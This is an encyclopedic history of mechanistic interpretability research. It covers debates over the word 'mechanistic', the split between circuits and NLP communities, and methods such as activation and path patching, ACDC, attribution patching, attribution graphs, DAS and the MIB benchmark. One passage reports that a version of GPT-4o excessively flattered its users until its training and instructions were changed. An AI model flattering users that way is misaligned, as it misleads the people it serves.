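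Olah's best-known public remarks concern the word "mechanistic" rather than priority. In 2024 he wrote that the term had "become an umbrella term for a variety of other things" since he introduced it for circuits.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

*Mechanistic?*, by Saphra and Wiegreffe, is mainly about how the meaning of "mechanistic" has changed, and it distinguishes four uses of the word. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. In the narrow cultural sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the mechanistic interpretability community. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

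The same study can be mechanistic in one sense and not in another:

| Example | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig's study of gender bias, which patched neurons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hewitt and Manning's probe for syntax trees | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A circuits researcher's catalogue of features, with no interventions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
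| An NLP study that tests only a model's answers | No | No | No | Yes |

Vig and colleagues' work satisfies the strictest test in the table, but the narrow cultural sense of the word would exclude it. Andreas wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on "the authors' social network".

Some researchers want an even narrower technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most early circuits research would not meet it. For example, an account of induction heads explains one part of the path, but not how the model detects repeated text or turns the copied token into a prediction.

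Saphra and Wiegreffe use Nanda's 2022 guide to show how hard it had become to separate mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability research. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and cited its culture and "research taste" rather than a strict technical criterion. His guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, even though it credited the method to ROME. Nanda and others later used gradients to approximate the effects of patching, a return to something close to the saliency methods that Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to get away from.

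### Separate forums, funding and habits of publication

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the division mainly to how people entered the field. Many members of the mechanistic community came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. From 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) helped these newcomers enter the field. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, gave millions of dollars in research grants.

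Until mid-2023, this community shared most of its results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops, and seldom published in academic venues. Some members argued against publication because a better understanding of models might help people build dangerous ones, while other members wanted closer contact with academics. Many NLP researchers did not know the community existed, and its members may have taken NLP researchers' absence from their forums as a lack of interest.

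NLP's institutions also discouraged contact. ACL restricted when authors could circulate preprints of papers under review, which was a poor fit for a fast-moving community. Saxon complained that the rule disadvantaged junior researchers relative to those who published at general machine learning conferences. ACL had dropped the rule by 2024.

These facts help explain the missing citations. A newcomer could learn about patching from a guide, discuss it in a Slack group and post results on a forum without encountering a reviewer who knew the 2020 papers. NLP reviewers would have been well placed to catch these omissions, though peer review does not guarantee correct citations.

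By 2024 NLP researchers had their own reasons to adopt the word "mechanistic". Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech reported that when he asked prospective PhD students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that advisers need students and funders need people to fund. They also credit the mechanistic community with much of the field's new popularity and say that nobody should take its energy for granted. But they warn that a shared label can make the field look more united than it is while researchers keep duplicating one another's work.

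### Shared venues

BlackboxNLP tried to bring the groups together in December 2023 by inviting mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel on the divide. Belinkov, one of the organisers, had already urged them on social media to submit papers to NLP venues, arguing that common conferences would help the community grow even if its members disagreed about methods. Nanda had by then rewritten his work on small networks for an academic audience, hoping to interest more academics in the field. But he conceded, in Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of the panel, that such efforts had not reached the specialised NLP venues. Mechanistic researchers preferred general machine learning conferences and their own new workshops.

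The most visible of these was the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2024. Its organisers included Nanda, Lawrence Chan of the causal scrubbing team, Atticus Geiger of the Stanford group and Mor Geva, who had studied feed-forward layers as memories. The programme was also mixed, and included Gorton's work on the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and a paper by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov on how to judge whether a circuit is faithful. David Bau and Max Tegmark helped organise another new series, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshops, which began the same year.

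In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out an agenda for the field. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and several universities, and included Nanda, Bau, Geiger and Geva. Casper, who had accused the community of insularity two years earlier, was also an author. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September.

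In August 2025 Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire held a meeting of academic and industry researchers called "Interpretability: the next 5 years". Christopher Potts, who had co-written the Stanford group's first paper on interchange interventions, posted a draft of his contribution, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). It treats the two traditions as one field. Its list of results that had improved AI systems includes both Anthropic's induction heads, which inspired better designs for another kind of language model, and his own group's causal abstraction, which improved methods for steering models.

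Potts disagreed with much of the mechanistic community about priorities. The argument he found hardest to answer was that interpretability had not made AI safer. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts still hoped that interpretability would help with safety in the long run, but he advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Saphra and Wiegreffe had noted in 2024 that safety researchers were already questioning the value of the work, and warned that if they lost interest, some of the field's people and money might leave with them.

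Other arguments now divide researchers regardless of their old communities. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated comic song from Stanford, imagines a feud between advocates of sparse autoencoders and advocates of causal methods, modelled on the rivalry between the rappers Biggie and Tupac. Its good-humoured notes deny that there is an interpretability Mafia.

By 2026 the broad technical sense of "mechanistic" seems to have become standard. A LessWrong user asked whether people really applied the term to linear probes, and another said yes, citing the posters at that year's ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. A related post explained to newcomers that the original project of reverse-engineering a network is now called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, while the plain term covers almost any use of a model's internals to understand its behaviour. One participant recommended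 Saphra and Wiegreffe's history to everyone entering the field.

Some of the old resentment remains. In another forum discussion, a critic asked why the community still mostly ignored outsiders' interpretability research. The critic also questioned Olah's choice of a new name to distance his work from methods with known weaknesses, because mechanistic methods had repeatedly failed in the same ways.

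## Activation patching becomes a shared method (2022–2025)

By 2024, circuits researchers and NLP researchers were running the same basic experiment under different names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. Its list of earlier work starts with a paper by Vig's team and includes the Stanford group's 2020 paper.

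By then, researchers had turned to practical problems. A patch tests one component at a time, while GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components. Patching the same model in slightly different ways could also lead to different conclusions.

### Patching a single connection

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything downstream. Path patching changes it only along chosen connections, so it can show whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the indirect object study, patched one sending head while holding all the other attention heads at their normal values, so that the patch could not reach the receiving head through any of them. The study recorded how this changed the receiving head, then ran the model again with only that change.

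Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Consider a toy network with two components. The first doubles the input x and adds the result to the residual stream. The second reads the stream, multiplies it by ten and adds that:

output = 10 × (2x + x) + 2x + x

For an input of 1, the first component contributes 2 and the output is 33. On an input of 3, the first component would contribute 6. A researcher can patch in this value in three ways:

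| Where the 6 replaces the 2 | Output |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 10 × (6 + 1) + 6 + 1 = 77 |
| Only in what the second component reads | 10 × (6 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 73 |
| Only in what goes straight to the output | 10 × (2 + 1) + 6 + 1 = 37 |

Ordinary patching finds a total effect of 44. Path patching shows that 40 of this passes through the second component and 4 goes directly to the output. (The parts add up here because the toy network is linear. In a real model they may not.)

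To handle many paths at once, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network as a tree, as causal scrubbing does, so that each path has its own copy of the input. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. These paths receive one input and all the others receive a second input, and if the hypothesis is right the output should not change. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change when only the unlisted paths get the second input) / (average change when every path gets it)

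They describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Path patching requires no hypothesis about what any component represents, and each test needs only two inputs. They also show that it computes a version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

The researchers tested causal scrubbing on induction heads in a two-layer model. Under the simple account, an induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head and reads everything else directly from the token embeddings. This account explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the loss. The figure rose to 48.6% when the researchers let the heads read what the first layer computes from the same token, and to 55.2% when they allowed matches of up to three tokens.

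They then looked for words on which the partial explanation did worse than the model. Many were names that had already appeared in the text. One of the two heads also seemed to copy earlier words of a kind that tends to recur, whether or not the preceding words match, which they call parroting. Adding paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. Causal scrubbing had also shown that the simple account was badly incomplete, though the two methods' percentages are not comparable.

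The score measures only whether the listed paths are sufficient. If seven identical components decide an answer by majority vote, a hypothesis that lists any four of them gets a perfect score even though it leaves out three components that do the same thing.

### Automating the search

The researchers in these studies chose which paths to test by inspecting the model and guessing. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the usual workflow into three steps. A researcher picks a behaviour and a way to measure it, divides the model into components, and then patches repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the last step:

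1. Start with the full graph of components and connections, and work backwards from the output.
2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted input, such as a sentence with different names.
3. If the model's predictions barely change, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move on to the next component.

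Let G be the full model, H the graph that remains so far, and H′ the same graph without the connection under test. ACDC deletes the connection if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The researcher chooses the threshold τ. A higher threshold deletes more connections and leaves a smaller circuit.

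Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had already explained by hand. One was GPT-2 small's tendency to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. The earlier researchers had already found all 68, which included all five types of component in their circuit. On the indirect object task, with τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all from the published circuit of 26.

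ACDC missed the negative name movers. Lowering the threshold τ to about 0.004 revealed these heads, along with several that the original study had not reported. ACDC also handles redundancy poorly. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, it deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

Conmy and colleagues, who did part of their work at Redwood, say that causal scrubbing inspired it. They describe ACDC as generating hypotheses and testing each with a restricted form of causal scrubbing, in which a connection either matters completely or not at all. This restricted form was fast enough to run thousands of times.

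For comparison, the ACDC team adapted two methods from NLP. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, learns which components to keep through training. The other method was the score that Michel, Levy and Neubig had used in 2019 to decide which attention heads to prune. With KL divergence and corrupted inputs, ACDC matched the published circuits better than either method on all three language tasks. The team also ran all three methods on networks with shuffled weights, which no longer perform the task. Like a control task for a probe, this tests whether a method finds structure that is not there. The two NLP methods were somewhat more prone to finding such structure than ACDC.

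ACDC has to run a new search for every behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) avoids this by using reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove connections. The agent is rewarded when the remaining circuit stays faithful under intervention. A single trained agent found faithful circuits for the twelve behaviours it was trained on and for others it had not seen.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching becomes impractical in large models because each patch needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

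Nanda had proposed a shortcut in *Attribution Patching*, the write-up of a project he began at Anthropic with Olah, Olsson, Elhage and Hume. Its name is confusingly close to activation patching. The method estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes:

estimated effect = (new activation − current activation) · gradient of the metric at the current activation

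The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. One run on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, give an estimate for every activation in the model. Nanda calculated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He recommended using it to generate hypotheses for more rigorous checking. It worked fairly well for small changes, such as a single head's output, but badly for the whole residual stream.

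The gradient-based estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, so it can be wrong where the model is nonlinear. Suppose the metric is max(0, a), and a patch changes a from −1 to 2. The metric rises from 0 to 2, so patching finds an effect of 2. The gradient at a = −1 is 0, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. Patching in the opposite direction gives an estimate of −3 × 1 = −3, although the real effect is −2.

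Kramár and colleagues found that attention heads often cause errors of the first kind. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query or key makes almost no difference, but a large one might redirect the attention entirely. To fix this, they recompute the attention exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. They found a second problem when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a tenth, at −9.9, shrinks the estimated total to 0.1. To reduce this risk, they repeat the backward pass with each layer's gradient set to zero in turn and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

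In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, the basic method found the most important components with less compute than any of the alternatives, and the corrections usually improved it. Most of these tests used only one pair of prompts. The researchers also assumed that users would check the top candidates by exact patching. That check catches components the estimate ranks too high, but not important ones it ranks too low to be checked.

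Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to connections and kept those with the largest estimates. Across three tasks, this recovered the published circuits better overall than ACDC did, though ACDC did better on one of them. But in the small model where they compared the estimates with exact patching, the match was weak, with an R² of 0.27. Both findings can hold because the test measures agreement with circuits that people found by hand, and a method can pick out the same connections without measuring their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues published the work in 2024 at BlackboxNLP, an NLP workshop whose organisers had been asking for papers from the circuits lineage.

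Attribution patching also brought back gradients, the basis of the saliency maps from which Olah had wanted to distance circuits research. Unlike those maps, it estimates the effect of a specific change inside the model, and researchers can check the estimate by making that change. Kramár and colleagues trace its approximation to papers by Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017. Conmy and colleagues show that the 2019 pruning score, once adapted to corrupted inputs, equals attribution patching apart from the sign.

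One remedy for attribution patching's errors also came from older work on explaining predictions. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the route from the old activation to the new one. As a goes from −1 to 2, the gradient of max(0, a) is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅔. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 3, gives the correct effect of 2. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe how Hanna and colleagues added this technique to the method for connections to make its circuits more faithful. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. But a correction based only on the starting point would not help at a = −1, because the function is flat around that point.

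### What a patch can show

Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed that researchers used many variants of patching and agreed little on which to prefer. One choice is the direction. A researcher can copy clean activations into a corrupted run to see whether they restore the behaviour, as causal tracing does, or copy corrupted activations into a clean run to see whether they break it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. Suppose components A and B feed C, which produces the answer:

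| How C works | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs only one of them | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

In the first case, only restoring activations would wrongly suggest that A is irrelevant. Only corrupting them would do the same in the second case, which resembles the backup heads in GPT-2. Restoring can also overstate one component's role. If C's clean output restores the answer, this is partly because that output reflects what A and B computed in the clean run.

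The corrupted prompt also determines what patching can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" is swapped with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This reveals components that handle the leader's identity, but none that encode that the answer should be a country, since both prompts call for one. They advise researchers to explore with narrow changes, then confirm a circuit with broad ones that vary everything it supposedly handles.

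Adding noise, as Meng and colleagues did for causal tracing, changes much more at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared noise with resampling on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. They tested two heads that they suspected of recognising that the word before the hyphen is a number:

| Head | Numerical continuation with noise | With a different number |
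|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Layer 6, head 1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads together | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Both heads seem to matter for producing a number when the corruption is noise, but neither does with resampling. If the researchers' suspicion is right, both results are correct, because noise destroys the information that a number is present, while resampling from a prompt with another number preserves it. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend using a second prompt rather than noise. They cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise level is only slightly below that in the ROME paper.

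Changing the metric can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose GPT-2 gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 5%, and a patch reduces these to 12% and 1% (invented figures). The patched component looks crucial if we measure the probability of "Mary". But "Mary" is still twelve times as likely as "John", so the logit difference has not changed. The component helps the model predict that a name comes next but does not affect which name. Nanda likes the logit difference because it cancels out the parts of the model that favour both names equally.

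### How faithfulness scores depend on the test

These choices affect judgements of whole circuits as well as single components. Conmy and colleagues reran ACDC with different metrics and with zeros in place of activations from corrupted inputs. The table shows how well ACDC recovered the published circuits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.5. The model in the last row is a small transformer built from a known program, so the correct circuit is certain.

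| Task | KL divergence, corrupted input | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, corrupted input | Task's own metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| Greater than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.461 | 0.491 |
| Python docstrings | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.929 |
| Reversing a list | – | – | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Replacing activations with zeros, rather than with values from corrupted inputs, gives worse results on the indirect object task and far better results on reversing a list. It can also change which method performs better. On the indirect object task with KL divergence, ACDC outperforms the 2019 pruning score when both use corrupted inputs, but does worse when both use zeros (0.539 against 0.792).

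The published circuits are uncertain standards. When Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the indirect object circuit as a set of connections and used a single sentence template, it recovered 79% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% in the original study. The docstring circuit, which is supposed to explain how a small model chooses the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, did much worse. The full model favours the correct name by an average logit difference of 0.48, but the published set of connections favours a wrong one, with a difference of −1.6. Its discoverers had tested only the heads because they had no software for testing individual connections. ACDC's near-perfect score of 0.982 therefore measures agreement with a circuit that cannot do the task on its own.

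In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested how faithfulness scores depend on choices such as whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, and whether to replace activations with averages or with activations from another input. The scores were highly sensitive to changes that look minor. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

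In the indirect object study, for example, the averages preserved the form of the sentence, so the circuit only had to select the name. With averages over ordinary web text, the circuit would also have to determine that a name was needed, and the same heads could get a much lower score even though the model was unchanged. A percentage is therefore informative only when reported with the ablation and metric that produced it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for discovering, evaluating and applying circuits, lists the paper by Miller and colleagues among its sources.

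### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing circuits in large language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explained it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

A graph of polysemantic neurons would be hard to read, so the researchers built a replacement model, in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the feed-forward networks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder in that it uses a few active features at a time, but it learns to imitate what the feed-forward networks compute instead of reconstructing their activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

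output of feed-forward network in layer n ≈ D₁ₙf₁ + D₂ₙf₂ + … + Dₙₙfₙ

Here fₖ lists how active the features in layer k are, and Dₖₙ holds the directions they write to layer n.

For a particular prompt, the researchers make this model match the original exactly. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and

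contribution = activity of the earlier feature × a weight that is fixed for this prompt

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which the researchers prune to the most influential parts. The calculation is close to attribution patching, but with attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's direct contribution to another's input is linear, so the gradient gives it exactly. Elhage and colleagues had used the same simplification in 2021.

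The error terms make the replacement model's output match the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way. To check a graph, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. For instance, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is much the same logic as an interchange intervention.

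Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did, which was half of the original explanation of induction heads. The graphs also leave the computation in their error terms unexplained.

Much of the method came from work that drew on both circuits research and NLP. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced circuits through transcoders, and Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, using gradients to estimate the effects of patches. Belinkov and Bau, who had both worked on ROME, were co-authors of the second paper. Ameisen and colleagues cite both papers.

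## Common benchmarks and head-to-head tests (2024–2026)

By 2024, researchers had many ways to find a circuit or the direction that stores a variable, but they had rarely compared them under the same conditions. Most papers tested a new method on one or two behaviours in one or two models. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey first posted in August 2024, Mueller and colleagues complained that most studies used ad hoc evaluations and compared a method only with others that intervened on the same kind of unit.

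Causal mediation, proposed as a common frame, lets researchers measure the indirect effects of neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions in activation space on the same scale. The available software had discouraged such comparisons because TransformerLens, a popular library, makes it easy to patch heads and neurons, while pyvene is built for patching subspaces that cut across many neurons.

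Mueller and colleagues also listed five qualities that researchers wanted in a circuit: faithfulness, completeness, minimality, success on new kinds of data, and understandability to people. They noted that researchers used "faithfulness" in two conflicting senses. Some wanted a circuit to reproduce everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance, while others wanted only the parts that help. GPT-2's negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name, belong in the first kind of circuit but not the second.

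### Learning where a variable is stored

The Stanford group's early interchange interventions swapped whole neurons, which researchers had to find by trial and error. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find variables spread across many neurons.

They illustrate the need for it with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

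h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). Suppose a researcher believes that h₁ stores the first input. She runs the network on (0, 1) and patches in h₁ from (1, 1), which is 0.60. If she is right, the network should answer yes, as if both inputs were 1. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers no.

She can instead rotate the hidden vector back by 20° so that its coordinates are x₁ and x₂. If she swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers yes. The network stored the first input separately, but along a direction that involves both neurons.

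In a real model nobody knows the right rotation. With DAS, the researcher starts from a random one and keeps the model's weights fixed. She swaps the chosen coordinates between pairs of inputs, compares the model's output with what the high-level algorithm predicts, and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until they agree as often as possible. If the variable lies along a single direction a, of length 1, the patched activation is

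h′ = h(base) + (a · h(source) − a · h(base)) a

so only the part of the vector along a changes. The researcher still has to decide how many directions to swap. A later version, Boundless DAS, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns this number during training.

DAS found a perfect match in both of the first tests. The first used a small network that takes two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. Swaps along the directions learned for the two comparisons always had the predicted effect. The second used a language model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a variable for this relation with 100% accuracy, but Geiger and colleagues showed that it could be split into separate representations of the two words. The model had stored the words together rather than the relation between them, which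 the accuracy score alone could not show.

### Probes against DAS

Researchers can also swap activations along the direction found by a linear probe. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses such swaps to compare DAS with probes and five other methods on 29 English grammar tasks. Each task has pairs of sentence openings that differ in one respect and need different continuations. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

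Each method used 400 training pairs to find one direction at each site in the model. The researchers then swapped activations along it in new pairs and measured how far the model's preference moved. If the base calls for "is" and the source for "are",

effect = log [ (P(is) / P(are) before the swap) × (P(are) / P(is) after the swap) ]

They took the best position in each layer and averaged over layers.

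Because DAS trains on the model's outputs, it might find a direction that forces the required answer even if the model has no mechanism for producing it. To check, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced the two continuations with "dog" and "give", which are unrelated to the grammar, and defined selectivity as the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The table shows averages for the largest of the nine models (6.9 billion parameters).

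| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 3.42 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the source's continuation by about 31, and an effect of 9.95 means a factor of about 21,000. But DAS could also make the model output arbitrary words ("dog" or "give"), so it lost three-quarters of its advantage over doing nothing. The probe was more selective than DAS in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. (A method's selectivity can exceed its effect if its swaps push the model away from the arbitrary word.) DAS found an effect even in an untrained model.

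The old worry about powerful probes now applied to a causal method. These results also make linear probes look better than the debate about them suggested, since the directions they found influenced the model's output. But the tasks suit linear probes because each involves a two-way distinction that one direction should be able to capture.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), was the most ambitious attempt at a common test. Presented at ICML, it brought together researchers from circuits interpretability and NLP. Its 23 authors also include Belinkov, Bau and Wiegreffe, and they thank Nanda and Potts for early feedback.

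MIB has two tracks. The first tests methods for finding circuits. That goal comes from circuits research, but many of the methods estimate the indirect effects that Vig's team introduced to NLP. The second track, which comes from the Stanford work on causal abstraction, tests methods for finding a named variable inside an activation vector.

Both tracks use the indirect object task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. One kind asks trivial questions, such as the colour of a box just described as brown, and tests only whether the model can handle the format. The other uses school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard set. Researchers had already studied the first two tasks extensively, so Mueller and colleagues added the others to prevent methods from succeeding just by being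 tuned to familiar examples.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so it is used only for the indirect object task. A fifth model, trained to implement a known circuit for that task, provides a correct answer to compare against.

MIB pairs every example with a predetermined corrupted input and keeps part of the test data private. For the indirect object task, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

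### How MIB scores circuits

To score a circuit C, the researchers patch everything outside it with activations from the second input and record m, the logit of the original input's answer minus that of the second input's answer. With N as the full model and ∅ as an empty circuit, in which they patch every component,

faithfulness f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4, and patching everything reverses it to −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 then has a faithfulness of 7/8, or 0.875.

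This score depends on how many connections the researcher keeps, so MIB evaluates each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It then computes two averages, one for each sense of faithfulness. If Cₖ is the circuit containing a proportion k of the connections,

circuit performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

circuit–model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A high performance ratio means that the circuits strongly promote the right answer, while a distance near zero means that they behave like the full model. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers and reaches a faithfulness of 1.5 scores better on the first measure but worse on the second, because its faithfulness is 0.5 above the full model's.

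Both averages give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for about 1% of the score, and those with more than 20% account for 80%. A method could recover nothing with 0.5% of the connections, recover everything from 1% onwards, and still have a distance of only about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 0.5% is roughly 160 connections, more than twice as many as ACDC kept to explain how the model completes a range of years. This makes MIB a weak test of whether a method can find circuits small enough for a person to study.

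The table shows the circuit–model distance for some of the methods (lower is better). The last column, for the model with the known circuit, shows how well each method ranks the correct connections above the others (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Indirect object, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC hard, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
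| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| With integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
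| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs performed best on average across both measures. Its performance ratio for Gemma on the indirect object task was 3.20, compared with 1.29 for basic attribution patching. The learned-mask method, which trains a switch for each connection, was competitive where the researchers could run it, but it needs too much memory for the larger models.

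Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, given that attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervention, did worse than random circuits in three of eleven cases by this measure.

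Attribution patching works much better on GPT-2 when it replaces activations with those from a second input than when it replaces them with averages (0.03 against 0.29, where lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the evaluation also patches in activations from a second input. But averages did slightly better at finding the known circuit (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better), so part of the apparent advantage on the other tasks may come from using the same ablation for the search and the test.

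### Finding variables

In MIB's second track, a researcher submits an algorithm's variable and the features of the model that she thinks hold it. In one example, the variable is the carried digit in an addition. The base input is 17 + 25, where the units add up to 12 and a 1 is carried, and the source is 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. Swapping only this variable should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. (For the indirect object task, the score is based on logits.)

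For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. A second question, the source, uses different letters to separate these two variables. Suppose the right answer to the base question is D, while the source labels its options E, Z, F and L and its third option is right. Copying the source's position into the base should produce C, the base's third letter, while copying the source's answer letter should produce F.

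This track adds a fifth task, RAVEL, which tests whether a method can change one fact about a city, such as its continent, without changing its country or language.

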